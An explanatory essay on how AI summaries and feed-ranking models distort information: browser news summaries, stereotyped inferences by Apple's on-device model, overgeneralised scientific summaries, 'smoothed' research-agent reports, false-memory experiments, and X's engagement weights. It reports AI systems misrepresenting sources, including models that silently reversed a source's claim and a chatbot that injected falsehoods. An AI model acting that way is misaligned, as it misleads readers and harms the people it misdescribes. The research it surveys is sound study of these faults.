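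Recent consumer products also flatten tone. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the built-in summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. The browsers toned down the slant in 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones, and kept 94.7 per cent of neutral articles neutral. They reduced anger in 56.1 per cent of the articles that expressed it and added anger to 2.3 per cent of the rest. They did less well with fear, reducing it in 21.2 per cent of fearful articles and adding it to 11.7 per cent of the others.

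These figures probably make the browsers look slightly better than they are. GPT-5.2 rated the slant, and its ratings matched human labels 80 per cent of the time in a small check. Some of the articles it rated as slanted were therefore probably already neutral, which would make their neutral summaries look like an improvement.

The flattening was also uneven. The browsers neutralised 41.2 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6 per cent of those hostile to them, whereas the two rates were almost equal for Democrats. The sample contained 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 835 favourable ones, a ratio of about five to one. Among the summaries that kept the original article's stance, the ratio rose to about 6.6 to one. A browser can therefore make individual articles more neutral while making the coverage as a whole more lopsided. Xia and colleagues suggest that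 the difference may come from how the articles express praise and hostility rather than from partisan bias in the models.

Summaries that flatten the tone of every article equally still cause problems. An article may be angry because its subject is outrageous, and a calm summary hides the writer's judgement of how urgent or serious the matter is. The calm tone also makes a partisan article look like a neutral report, so the reader has less reason to look for another view.

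Studies differ on whether automatic summaries favour centrist views. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine leading models drifted towards centrist framing when they summarised news, though Grok 4 expressed an ideology most readily. But Huang and colleagues found that when models combined several articles, the summaries gave centrist sources too little weight and partisan ones too much. A centrist report may contain few distinctive claims, so a model that selects for differences between sources could easily give it little weight, though neither team tested this explanation.

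### Mentions of group identity

Summarising a story about a person involves choosing which facts to keep. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the non-profit group AI Forensics, examined how often Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters, kept a person's ethnicity in its summaries. The group wrote 200 fictitious news stories in four versions that differed only in the protagonist's stated ethnicity, and had the model summarise each version ten times. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53 per cent of the time when the protagonist was White, 64 per cent when Black, and over 80 per cent when Hispanic or Asian. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives the figures for Hispanic and Asian protagonists as 86 and 89 per cent.

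Each of these summaries may be accurate, but the harm builds up over many of them. A regular reader learns the ethnicity of most Asian suspects or prizewinners but only about half of the White ones, so being White becomes the default and other ethnicities appear to be part of the story. The audit found a smaller difference between men and women in summaries of 200 real BBC headlines. According to The Decoder, the model kept women's first names in 80 per cent of summaries and men's in 69 per cent, and more often referred to men by surname alone, a form that research associates with higher status.

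The rest of the audit concerned invented links between people and facts. AI Forensics built more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have kept the ambiguity, but in 77 per cent of cases the model attached the pronoun to one person. Of those choices, 67 per cent followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. About half of all the summaries therefore contained a stereotyped claim that the source did not support.

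A further 900 scenarios covered characteristics such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. The model invented an association in 15 per cent of them, and 72 per cent of those associations were stereotyped. In one case, the text said that one of two clients had tested positive without specifying which, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client.

AI Forensics then ran the same scenarios on Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters as Apple's model. It invented associations in 6 per cent of cases, and The Decoder reports that 59 per cent of these were stereotyped. This means about 3.5 per cent of its summaries contained stereotyped inventions, compared with 11 per cent for Apple's model. The small size of a phone's model therefore does not explain Apple's results. Apple says in its principles that it works continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and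 systemic biases.

These percentages do not show how often Apple's summaries contain stereotypes in daily use. AI Forensics wrote the scenarios to provoke particular faults and ran them through Apple's developer tools, not through real users' notifications. AppleInsider considers the reliance on ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw, because real messages may seldom contain them. A friend's earlier messages would also often make it clear who "she" is. The audit included no human-written summaries for comparison, so it cannot show whether journalists condensing the same stories would have mentioned ethnicity more evenly.

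Constructed texts are much better evidence of a difference in treatment. When two stories differ in one word and their summaries differ consistently over thousands of runs, that word must be the cause. The results also describe a model that Apple has since replaced. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) reports that Apple's next generation of models drew on Google's Gemini, and that the company had not published benchmark results when it announced them.

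Rickman's experiment was less artificial because it used real records of 617 older people in London. Rickman used a language model to swap the gender throughout each record, then compared four models' summaries of the two versions. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It described one man as having been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but described the woman in the matching record as having "health complications". Gemma was also far more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…") instead of the person.

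Almost none of this slant came from invented facts. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records, and found 18 cases out of about 1.6 million possible ones. Instead, Gemma left out or softened facts about women that it stated plainly about men. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, so a council could avoid much of the problem by testing models before buying one. The study covered short records and models from 2024, and did not measure whether the wording changed anyone's care.

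In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists reviewed model-written summaries of people's life stories. They found more racial stereotypes in the summaries about Black people and, unexpectedly, more gender stereotypes in summaries about men than in those about women.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Scientific papers qualify their findings with doses, dates and descriptions of who took part. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses and the time limit, and added a claim of safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

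The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

- A finding about the people studied becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
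- A description becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of at least one of these kinds. In summaries of the same 100 abstracts, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. ChatGPT-4o's figure rose to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee also had a good human baseline, since experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* had summarised 100 of the same medical articles. The odds of an over-broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. A university press office might have done worse than these experts, who write for doctors.

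The main objection is that the method counts small changes. It counts a change from "coffee did not increase" irregular heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them as a broadening, though many readers would not notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified and useful, and they did not judge which ones the evidence supported. Even so, readers cannot recover a dose or age limit that the summary omits. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models also interpret unqualified statements differently, so models may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would consider justified.

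Newer systems that read many documents have a related fault. They sometimes draw conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents allow. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing" and studies it in seven systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. One report concluded that a certain method of generating images was more promising than its rival. A paper it cited found that people preferred the method's images, but a rival model scored higher in another test in the same paper.

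To measure smoothing, one AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and a second searched for exceptions and contrary results. A language model then rated the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A rating of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially misleading. The share of such conclusions, across four sets of questions, was

| System | Materially smoothed conclusions |
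|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | 23–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 | 45–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Claude did relatively well on single abstracts but not on this task. The ratings depend on a model's judgement of what is misleading, so the differences between systems are more informative than the exact levels.

Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six current systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted papers that the systems could not see. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it stated this plainly for only 8 per cent. It usually acknowledged that a question was open but described earlier papers as having already covered most of it. When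 the systems checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of their own 34 wrong claims that a paper came close to answering the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they wrote. The errors therefore come more from how the systems write answers than from how they read sources.

### What a neutral summary would be

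Summaries that try to avoid slant by giving every side a hearing mislead readers when one side is wrong. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected Google results on "chemtrails" and 15-minute cities for a week in January 2026. "Chemtrails" refers to the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. The 15-minute city is an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents.

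On both 15-minute cities and chemtrails, AI Overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theory, though often briefly and without giving reasons. But 12.5 per cent of the Overviews on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One included the statement that control was where "critics focus their backlash". This is true of the critics and would pass a claim-by-claim check, but it makes the theory seem more credible than the evidence warrants. Overviews on chemtrails, a much older theory that Google has acted against before, rarely mentioned the conspiracy.

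A "neutral" summary can mean one that is proportional to its sources, to the evidence or to what the reader needs. Suppose a search on 15-minute cities retrieves ten pages, six about the planning idea and four about the conspiracy theory surrounding it. A summary proportional to its sources would give the conspiracy theory 40 per cent of its space. A summary proportional to the evidence would give it one sentence and call it false. A resident who has just received a council notice needs to know which roads will close, so a summary proportional to that need would focus on the closures, even if only one page mentions them.

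A summary of a single document should give views the same weight as the source does. Somebody who asks for a summary of an angry editorial presumably wants its argument, and a summary that corrects or softens it is unfaithful. With several documents, this standard reproduces any slant in the search results. It also leads to conflicting rules. If six articles lean left, two are centrist and two lean right, a summary can mirror that mix or give each group a third of the space, but cannot do both. Huang and colleagues scored their models on both rules, on neutral tone and on preserving the sources' attitudes towards the people they mention, and no model family did well on every measure. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because a summary of ten harsh articles about a minister cannot both have a neutral tone and preserve their harshness.

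Giving each view space in proportion to the evidence for it prevents false balance, and is the better standard for a search engine answering a factual question. But it requires the software to judge what is true, which is risky. In the safety-training experiment described in the previous section, models that disagreed with a source sometimes reported the opposite of its claim without telling the reader. Evidence also cannot settle how much space each side deserves on questions of value, such as abortion.

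A good human assistant would go by what the reader needs. The summary of Mrs Smith's record fails by that standard, because a care manager reads such records to decide who requires help. The software often has to guess the need from the wording of a request alone, which can make matters worse. Kasianenko and colleagues found that searches containing suspicious terms, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced noticeably different Overviews from plain searches. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, which first published their article, that Overviews aim to match web content to the words in a query. A user who already believes there is a plot behind 15-minute cities may therefore get an answer built around it.

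Equal treatment is a more modest requirement that developers can apply without choosing between these standards. Rickman's version requires a summary to stay the same if only the person's gender changes. Apple's model could have satisfied a similar rule for ethnicity by always mentioning it or by never mentioning it, and the rule does not determine which would be better. Equal treatment also does not fit every text. Rickman had to exclude records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation.

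## What flawed summaries do to readers' memory and choices

A faulty summary causes harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. Suppose a manager attends a long meeting on Monday and on Wednesday reads an automatic summary that names the wrong colleague as the person who agreed to cut the budget. The summary is clear and otherwise matches what she remembers, so she doesn't open the transcript. On Friday she confronts that colleague, certain that she heard the promise herself.

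Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, mostly in short experiments. The evidence is strongest on how a false detail gets into memory and weakest on how often readers go back to the source.

### Whether readers open the source

Most of the evidence on source-checking is indirect, and Google's click totals, mentioned earlier, can't be turned into a rate. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, note that Wikipedia has reported a substantial drop in traffic. Wikipedia blames generative AI, because summaries based on its articles can replace a visit.

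A fall in visits suggests that many readers stop at the summary, but it doesn't measure how often they check claims. Some of the lost visitors probably only wanted a simple fact, such as a date, and would never have compared two accounts. Readers who open a linked page don't necessarily verify the claim, and audits of AI Overviews often found that the page didn't contain it.

Participants in the memory experiments could not consult the source during the test, so the results show only how flawed summaries affect people who don't look at it again. In ordinary life, some readers would look, and the average effect would be smaller.

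### A road sign remembered from the text

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) examined the quality of AI summaries and their effect on memory. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, the American equivalent of "give way".

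The team asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times each for a factual, neutral summary of each clip, at least 300 words long. According to SmarterArticles' account of the study, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the collision. Each contained seven to 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 per cent of the central details, and 60 per cent of the summaries added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. In one summary, the pedestrian moved slightly but did not enter the road.

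These rates come from two models, one prompt and two animated clips, so they are a poor guide to how often AI misdescribes video in general, let alone text. Asking for 300 words about 25 seconds of action may also have encouraged padding. Even so, it is remarkable that long, fluent accounts consistently left out the main event.

For the second part, the researchers analysed answers from 328 people. Each person watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it, and answered 12 two-option questions. The key question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 44.8 per cent of those whose summary named the wrong sign. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on this 39-point gap is about 10 points, so chance is not a plausible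 explanation.

The researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to swap the sign, so they controlled exactly what was wrong. They therefore tested a small, plausible error rather than the omissions that dominated the first part of the study. The experiment doesn't show whether people would forget the collision if a summary left it out.

Psychologists have studied this effect, known as the misinformation effect, since the 1970s. SmarterArticles describes a series of 1978 experiments in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 1,242 people slides of a car accident and then gave some of them false information. They too swapped a stop sign and a yield sign. False information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than right after the slides.

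Sim and colleagues also showed people the summary just before the test, so their result may be close to the largest effect a single wrong detail can have. The comparison group read an accurate summary, which presumably reminded them of the right sign. A comparison with people who had read no summary would probably show a smaller drop.

It is also unclear what changed in people's minds. SmarterArticles calls 44.8 per cent "worse than a coin toss", but in a group of about 160 people that figure is not statistically different from chance. Everybody may have been guessing, or about half may have followed the text while the rest relied on what they had seen. Participants had not forgotten the whole scene, since 96.6 per cent correctly remembered whether it took place by day or night. Some may never have noticed the sign and accepted the summary's version. Whether they forgot the sign or never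 noticed it hardly matters for a witness statement, because the wrong sign ends up in the statement either way.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants accepted the false detail at the same rate whether researchers told them that an AI model or a person had written the summary. It also reports that neither their familiarity with AI nor their trust in it made a difference.

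In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a person or a machine had written it. A disclaimer had no effect. A warning beforehand made people trust AI text less but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. Debunking the false content afterwards worked better. A label identifies a text's author but not its errors, so even suspicious readers don't know which claims to reject.

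### Misleading summaries and misleading chatbots

Another experiment found a much weaker effect from summaries. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes how Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, the researchers divided them into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. Two groups read GPT-4o summaries, which were accurate for one group and contained some false claims for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which gave one group only accurate information and mixed in falsehoods for the other.

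Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, including five about the false claims. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones, and were the least confident in their answers. *Slip Through the Chat*, an online account of the experiment, reports that false memories were 2.92 times as likely after the misleading chat as after reading the article alone. People who read the misleading summary also had slightly more false memories, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

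This doesn't show that misleading summaries are harmless, because a study with 36 people in each group could easily miss a moderate effect. With groups that small, a standard comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

The conditions were also easier for participants than in the road sign experiment, where Sim and colleagues waited at least a day and made participants choose one of two signs. Here, participants had read the article only a short time earlier and could answer "unsure". Together, the results suggest that a wrong summary has the most influence once people have begun to forget the original, which is also when they are most likely to want a summary.

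The difference between chat and summary may arise because a person in a conversation has to respond to a false claim instead of just reading past it. Chatbots can also mislead through questions. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an earlier experiment by Pataranutaporn, in which people watched footage of an armed robbery and some then answered misleading questions, which altered their testimony. Assistants increasingly let users ask follow-up questions about a summary, so an error in the summary could start a misleading conversation.

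### Reviews that changed from bad to good

A summary can also affect a decision without changing anyone's memory, because many people read only the summary. The published version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025), whose measurements of tone appear in the previous section, added a test with human readers. About 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy the products. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary and in 52 per cent after reading an original review.

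The paper and the university describe this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between 52 and 84 per cent. In relative terms, people were about 62 per cent more likely to say they would buy (84 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.62).

That is a large effect, but it came from unusual summaries. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, Alessa and colleagues found that only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, depending on the model. If two summaries in every hundred did this, and each raised willingness to buy by 32 points, the average increase over all hundred would be

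0.02 × 32 = 0.64

or less than one percentage point. The more common shift, from praise to neutrality, might even reduce sales. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can sway a buyer, not that AI summaries generally make people buy more.

The test was also small, and participants stated an intention to buy but spent no money. Peer reviewers of the paper by Alessa and colleagues called it a pilot study. It still received wide coverage, some of it inaccurate. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that the AI had "hallucinated" 60 per cent of the time when asked about the products. According to UC San Diego, that rate came from questions about news items, so the article's human writer had merged two separate findings.

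### When summaries improve knowledge

An accurate summary can teach people more than a longer or denser text. Karell and colleagues ran two experiments on this in 2024 and published them in December 2025. In the first, 193 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a blog post by experts or a ChatGPT summary of about 500 words. In the second, about 1,900 people read about the strike and about student protests that began in California in 1968. Some read ChatGPT summaries, and others read Wikipedia articles that the researchers had edited to a similar length.

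In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions than readers of the human-written text. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average reader of an AI summary did better than about 68 per cent of the other group. The benefit appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy. It was no smaller when the researchers told readers that AI had written the text, which fits the finding that labels did not protect people from errors.

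Karell and colleagues also had ChatGPT write conservative and liberal versions of each summary. Readers of the slanted versions still outscored readers of Wikipedia on a test of facts that all the texts contained. The test didn't measure whether the slant influenced readers' opinions of the strikers or the students.

The design favoured AI. In the first experiment, ChatGPT received the test questions and their answers before it wrote the summary. In the second, the researchers chose questions that every text could answer. Omissions therefore could not lower anyone's score, and invented details were unlikely to. Participants also took the test immediately after reading, so the study does not show how much they would have remembered a week later.

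These results don't conflict with the road sign experiment. Karell and colleagues suggest that AI summaries work well because they are clear and easy to read, and the summaries' sentences did tend to be shorter than Wikipedia's. Clear writing probably helps readers remember false statements too. The experiments measured recall of isolated facts, which is only one part of knowledge. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports a disadvantage in depth. A summary may be better for learning the date of a strike, but reading several sources may teach more about why it failed.

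### Reviewers who read the draft first

Organisations often respond to worries about AI errors by having a person check the output (a "human in the loop"). Police officers in several American states, for example, file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. An officer who was at the scene can check the draft against memory. Sim and colleagues conclude from their results that this memory is no longer an independent check if reading the draft changes it.

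Officers who review a draft report are likely to catch some errors much more reliably than others. An officer who saw a car hit a pedestrian would surely notice if the draft left out the collision, but could more easily miss an error about a road sign, which may even seem familiar after a second reading. The errors that survive are therefore likely to be small and plausible, and the officer's signature gives them extra authority. If the officer later repeats one in court, the testimony and the report will appear to confirm each other, although both come from the same mistake.

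In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The faulty report impaired people's memory and changed their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. This would be troubling if it also held for police officers who review reports. However, participants had only read about the incident, and someone who was there might remember it more firmly.

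The researchers also tried two safeguards: asking people to look for errors in the report, and having them watch body-camera footage. The journal abstract calls these "largely effective", but a conference abstract on the same work, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more cautiously describes "partial protection".

Watching footage of an event may not protect people from errors in a written account of it. CREST's *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news* describes a study in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton and also read the officer's error-filled report. When questioned later, they often gave answers that matched the report. People can't rely on software to interpret the footage either, since Princeton Engineering's *AI tools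 can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) found that models failed to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had drawn a gun, in one case out of four.

The memory findings suggest that it helps if reviewers who were at the event write down what they remember before opening the draft, because the draft cannot alter that record. Reviewers who were not there have no memory to distort, but they cannot tell from the draft alone what is missing, so they have to compare it with the recording or transcript. Asking either kind of reviewer to confirm that the summary "looks right" is a weak safeguard, because a fluent error can look right even to someone who saw what happened.

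## How ranking models learn bias from user behaviour

A ranking model can learn bias from user behaviour without anyone writing a rule that favours one kind of post. It learns which posts to show, and in what order, mostly from what users did before, and any bias in the feed lies in that selection and order. X's engineers removed every hand-built feature from their ranking model, but it can still learn from users to prefer some authors or topics. Readers can't check a feed for bias the way they can check a summary, because it has no source to compare it with.

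The bias can come from the data, the objective or the model. Suppose a news app keeps placing national stories above local ones. Readers may have clicked on national stories more often only because the app had already put them at the top. Or the developers may have trained the model to maximise comments, which national politics attracts in large numbers. The model itself may also be the cause, for instance if it underrates any story with few readers. The remedies differ, since cleaner click data would not help if the developers had chosen the wrong objective.

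### Position, exposure and popularity

People click only on what they notice, and they notice the top of a list far more than the bottom. A simple model of clicking separates noticing from wanting:

chance of a click = chance of looking × relevance

Relevance here means the chance that someone who looks at an item clicks on it. Suppose the app shows two local stories 1,000 times each, and both have a relevance of 0.5. The first is usually near the top, where 80 per cent of people look at it, and the second is further down, where 20 per cent do.

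| | Times shown | Chance of looking | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story | 1,000 | 0.8 | 400 | 500 |
| Second story | 1,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 500 |

A model trained on the raw clicks would rate the first story as four times as appealing as the second and keep it at the top. Dividing each story's clicks by the chance that a reader looks at it gives the two stories equal scores. Engineers call that chance the propensity and the method inverse propensity weighting. During training, each click on the first story counts as 1.25 clicks (1 ÷ 0.8) and each click on the second as 5 (1 ÷ 0.2).

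A log records which stories users clicked, but not which ones they looked at. One way to estimate the chance that users look at each place in the feed is to swap stories between places at random for a small share of users. Over many swaps, each place holds equally good stories on average, so a difference in clicks must come from the place. If the top place gets four times as many clicks as the fifth, people look there about four times as often, and that ratio is enough to compare stories shown in the two places. The drawback is that users in the experiment get a worse feed.

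Any error in the estimate carries over into the ranking. If the engineers assume that 10 per cent of people look at the second story when 20 per cent do, they will credit it with 1,000 corrected clicks and rank it far above its equal. The method is also unreliable for places where people rarely look. With a 1 per cent chance of looking, 1,000 showings produce about five clicks, each counting as 100, and chance typically changes that number by about two. The estimated relevance would be 0.5, with a typical error of 0.22, compared with an error of 0.02 for the story at the top. Engineers can cap the weights to make such estimates more stable, but that brings back part of the bias.

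The formula also assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. But people may trust the ranking and choose the top result even after looking at two equally good ones, and dividing by the chance of looking doesn't remove those extra clicks. The formula can't correct for misleading headlines either, because people really did click on them.

Exposure bias arises because a ranking model learns only from reactions to what an earlier version of the system showed. Dividing clicks by views cannot correct for this, because an item that nobody saw has neither. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that over 97 per cent of clicks in web search fall on the first page of results. On X, a request gathers a few thousand posts and puts 35 in the feed, according to a blogger's reading of the code (JOPR, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*).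 If developers count a missing click as a lack of interest, the model will learn that people dislike posts they never had a chance to see.

X's code includes a partial remedy. The version that JOPR examined could lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around place 15 or 16. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by December 2026 the limit was 50,000 followers, and X tried new posts only on people who read the post's language. This gives the model some data on newcomers. But place 16 has only about a quarter of the weight of first place under the attention formula from the first section, so a newcomer's clicks still need correcting for position.

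Popularity bias is a model's tendency to rank popular items higher than their relevance justifies. It can arise without a rule about popularity. X's scoring formula, for example, contains no count of the likes a post already has. The bias comes partly from uneven data, since an item that many people see has more chances to collect clicks.

The rest can come from the model's caution. Suppose readers click on an average story 10 per cent of the time when they look at it. A new story has 5 clicks from 10 looks, and an established one has 5,000 from 10,000, so both have a rate of 50 per cent. To avoid being misled by luck, a model might add 100 imaginary looks at the average rate to each record:

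- new story: (5 + 10) ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 0.14
- established story: (5,000 + 10) ÷ (10,000 + 100) ≈ 0.50

The caution is reasonable because five clicks out of ten could easily be chance. But it ranks the new story far below one that readers liked equally well, and the low rank slows the collection of data that could correct the ranking. Repeated retraining can make this worse, as the next section explains.

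### The engagement score

Even perfect data leave open what the model should aim for. Most large feeds combine several predicted actions into one engagement score:

score = sum of (weight × predicted chance of the action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. These weights are invented for illustration.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |
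| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54 |

Post B ranks higher although people are less than half as likely to like it. Any reply weight above 1.5 would produce the same ranking. The formula also counts grateful and furious replies equally. Even if the predictions are entirely accurate, the ranking favours posts that start arguments because of the weights people chose.

Twitter published such a formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* called a first for a major social media platform. Bekavac and Mayer recount that the documentation at the time gave replies 27 times the weight of likes, and that this multiple rose to 150 when the author of the original post reacted to the reply.

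X released the code for a new ranking system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* says the new model, Phoenix, works from a user's behaviour, including time spent on posts and visits to profiles. The scoring formula kept the same form, and X's May update lists 15 predicted actions, four of which lower a post's score.

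The working weights followed on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like". The main ones were

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
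| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply therefore had ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the invented example, so post B would still outrank post A, scoring 0.27 to A's 0.10. The negative weights could reverse the order. If post B also had a 0.5 per cent chance of a "not interested" mark and post A had none, B's score would fall by 0.216 to 0.054, below A's. A feed that rewards replies can still rank irritating posts lower if irritated users mark them "not interested" instead of replying.

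People quickly misread the table, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468. Antipov notes that X added an explanation to the code the next day. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence.

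The large positive weights also don't show which actions contribute most to a post's score. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.05 per cent chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and copying the link adds only 0.01. Without knowing how common each action is, outsiders can't use the weights to establish the claim in Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, that the system focuses mainly on driving shares.

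The weights also change. Mick found that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had moved in several steps from −43.2 to −55.72. An audit of the feed may therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

### Replying to what one dislikes

An engagement score works well only if people engage with what they value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., PNAS, August 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

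The survey used a standard psychological scheme of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules. A language model trained on human ratings then labelled the values each post expressed. For each participant, the researchers counted a post from a followed account as amplified if X had selected it for the ranked feed. The results therefore reflect X's selection and not the participant's choice of whom to follow. Posts from accounts the participant didn't follow also fill much of the For You feed, but the results don't cover them.

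For each participant, the researchers ranked the values by how much that person cared about them and compared this with a ranking of the values in the posts. On their scale, 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Values compared with the participant's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
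| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the participant liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the participant reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the participant replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's selection of posts from those accounts had a weak negative correlation with their values, averaging −0.15 across all participants. This doesn't mean that every user saw a feed full of posts they opposed. X favoured posts expressing tradition, security and conformity, and disadvantaged posts expressing care and concern for others. Both Democrats and Republicans underestimated the mismatch, thinking that the values X amplified were mildly in line with their own.

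Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the gap. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they also replied to things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, which would matter little if all actions counted equally. If a reply had 27 times the weight of every other action, as it did relative to likes in 2023, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total:

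(0.068 × 27) ÷ (0.068 × 27 + 0.932) ≈ 0.66

At the August 2026 ratio of ten to one, the share would still be about 42 per cent. This is a rough estimate because reposts and likes have different weights, but it shows how a rare action can influence what a feed shows. If someone argues with one post in an evening and likes a dozen others, the model may learn mainly from the argument.

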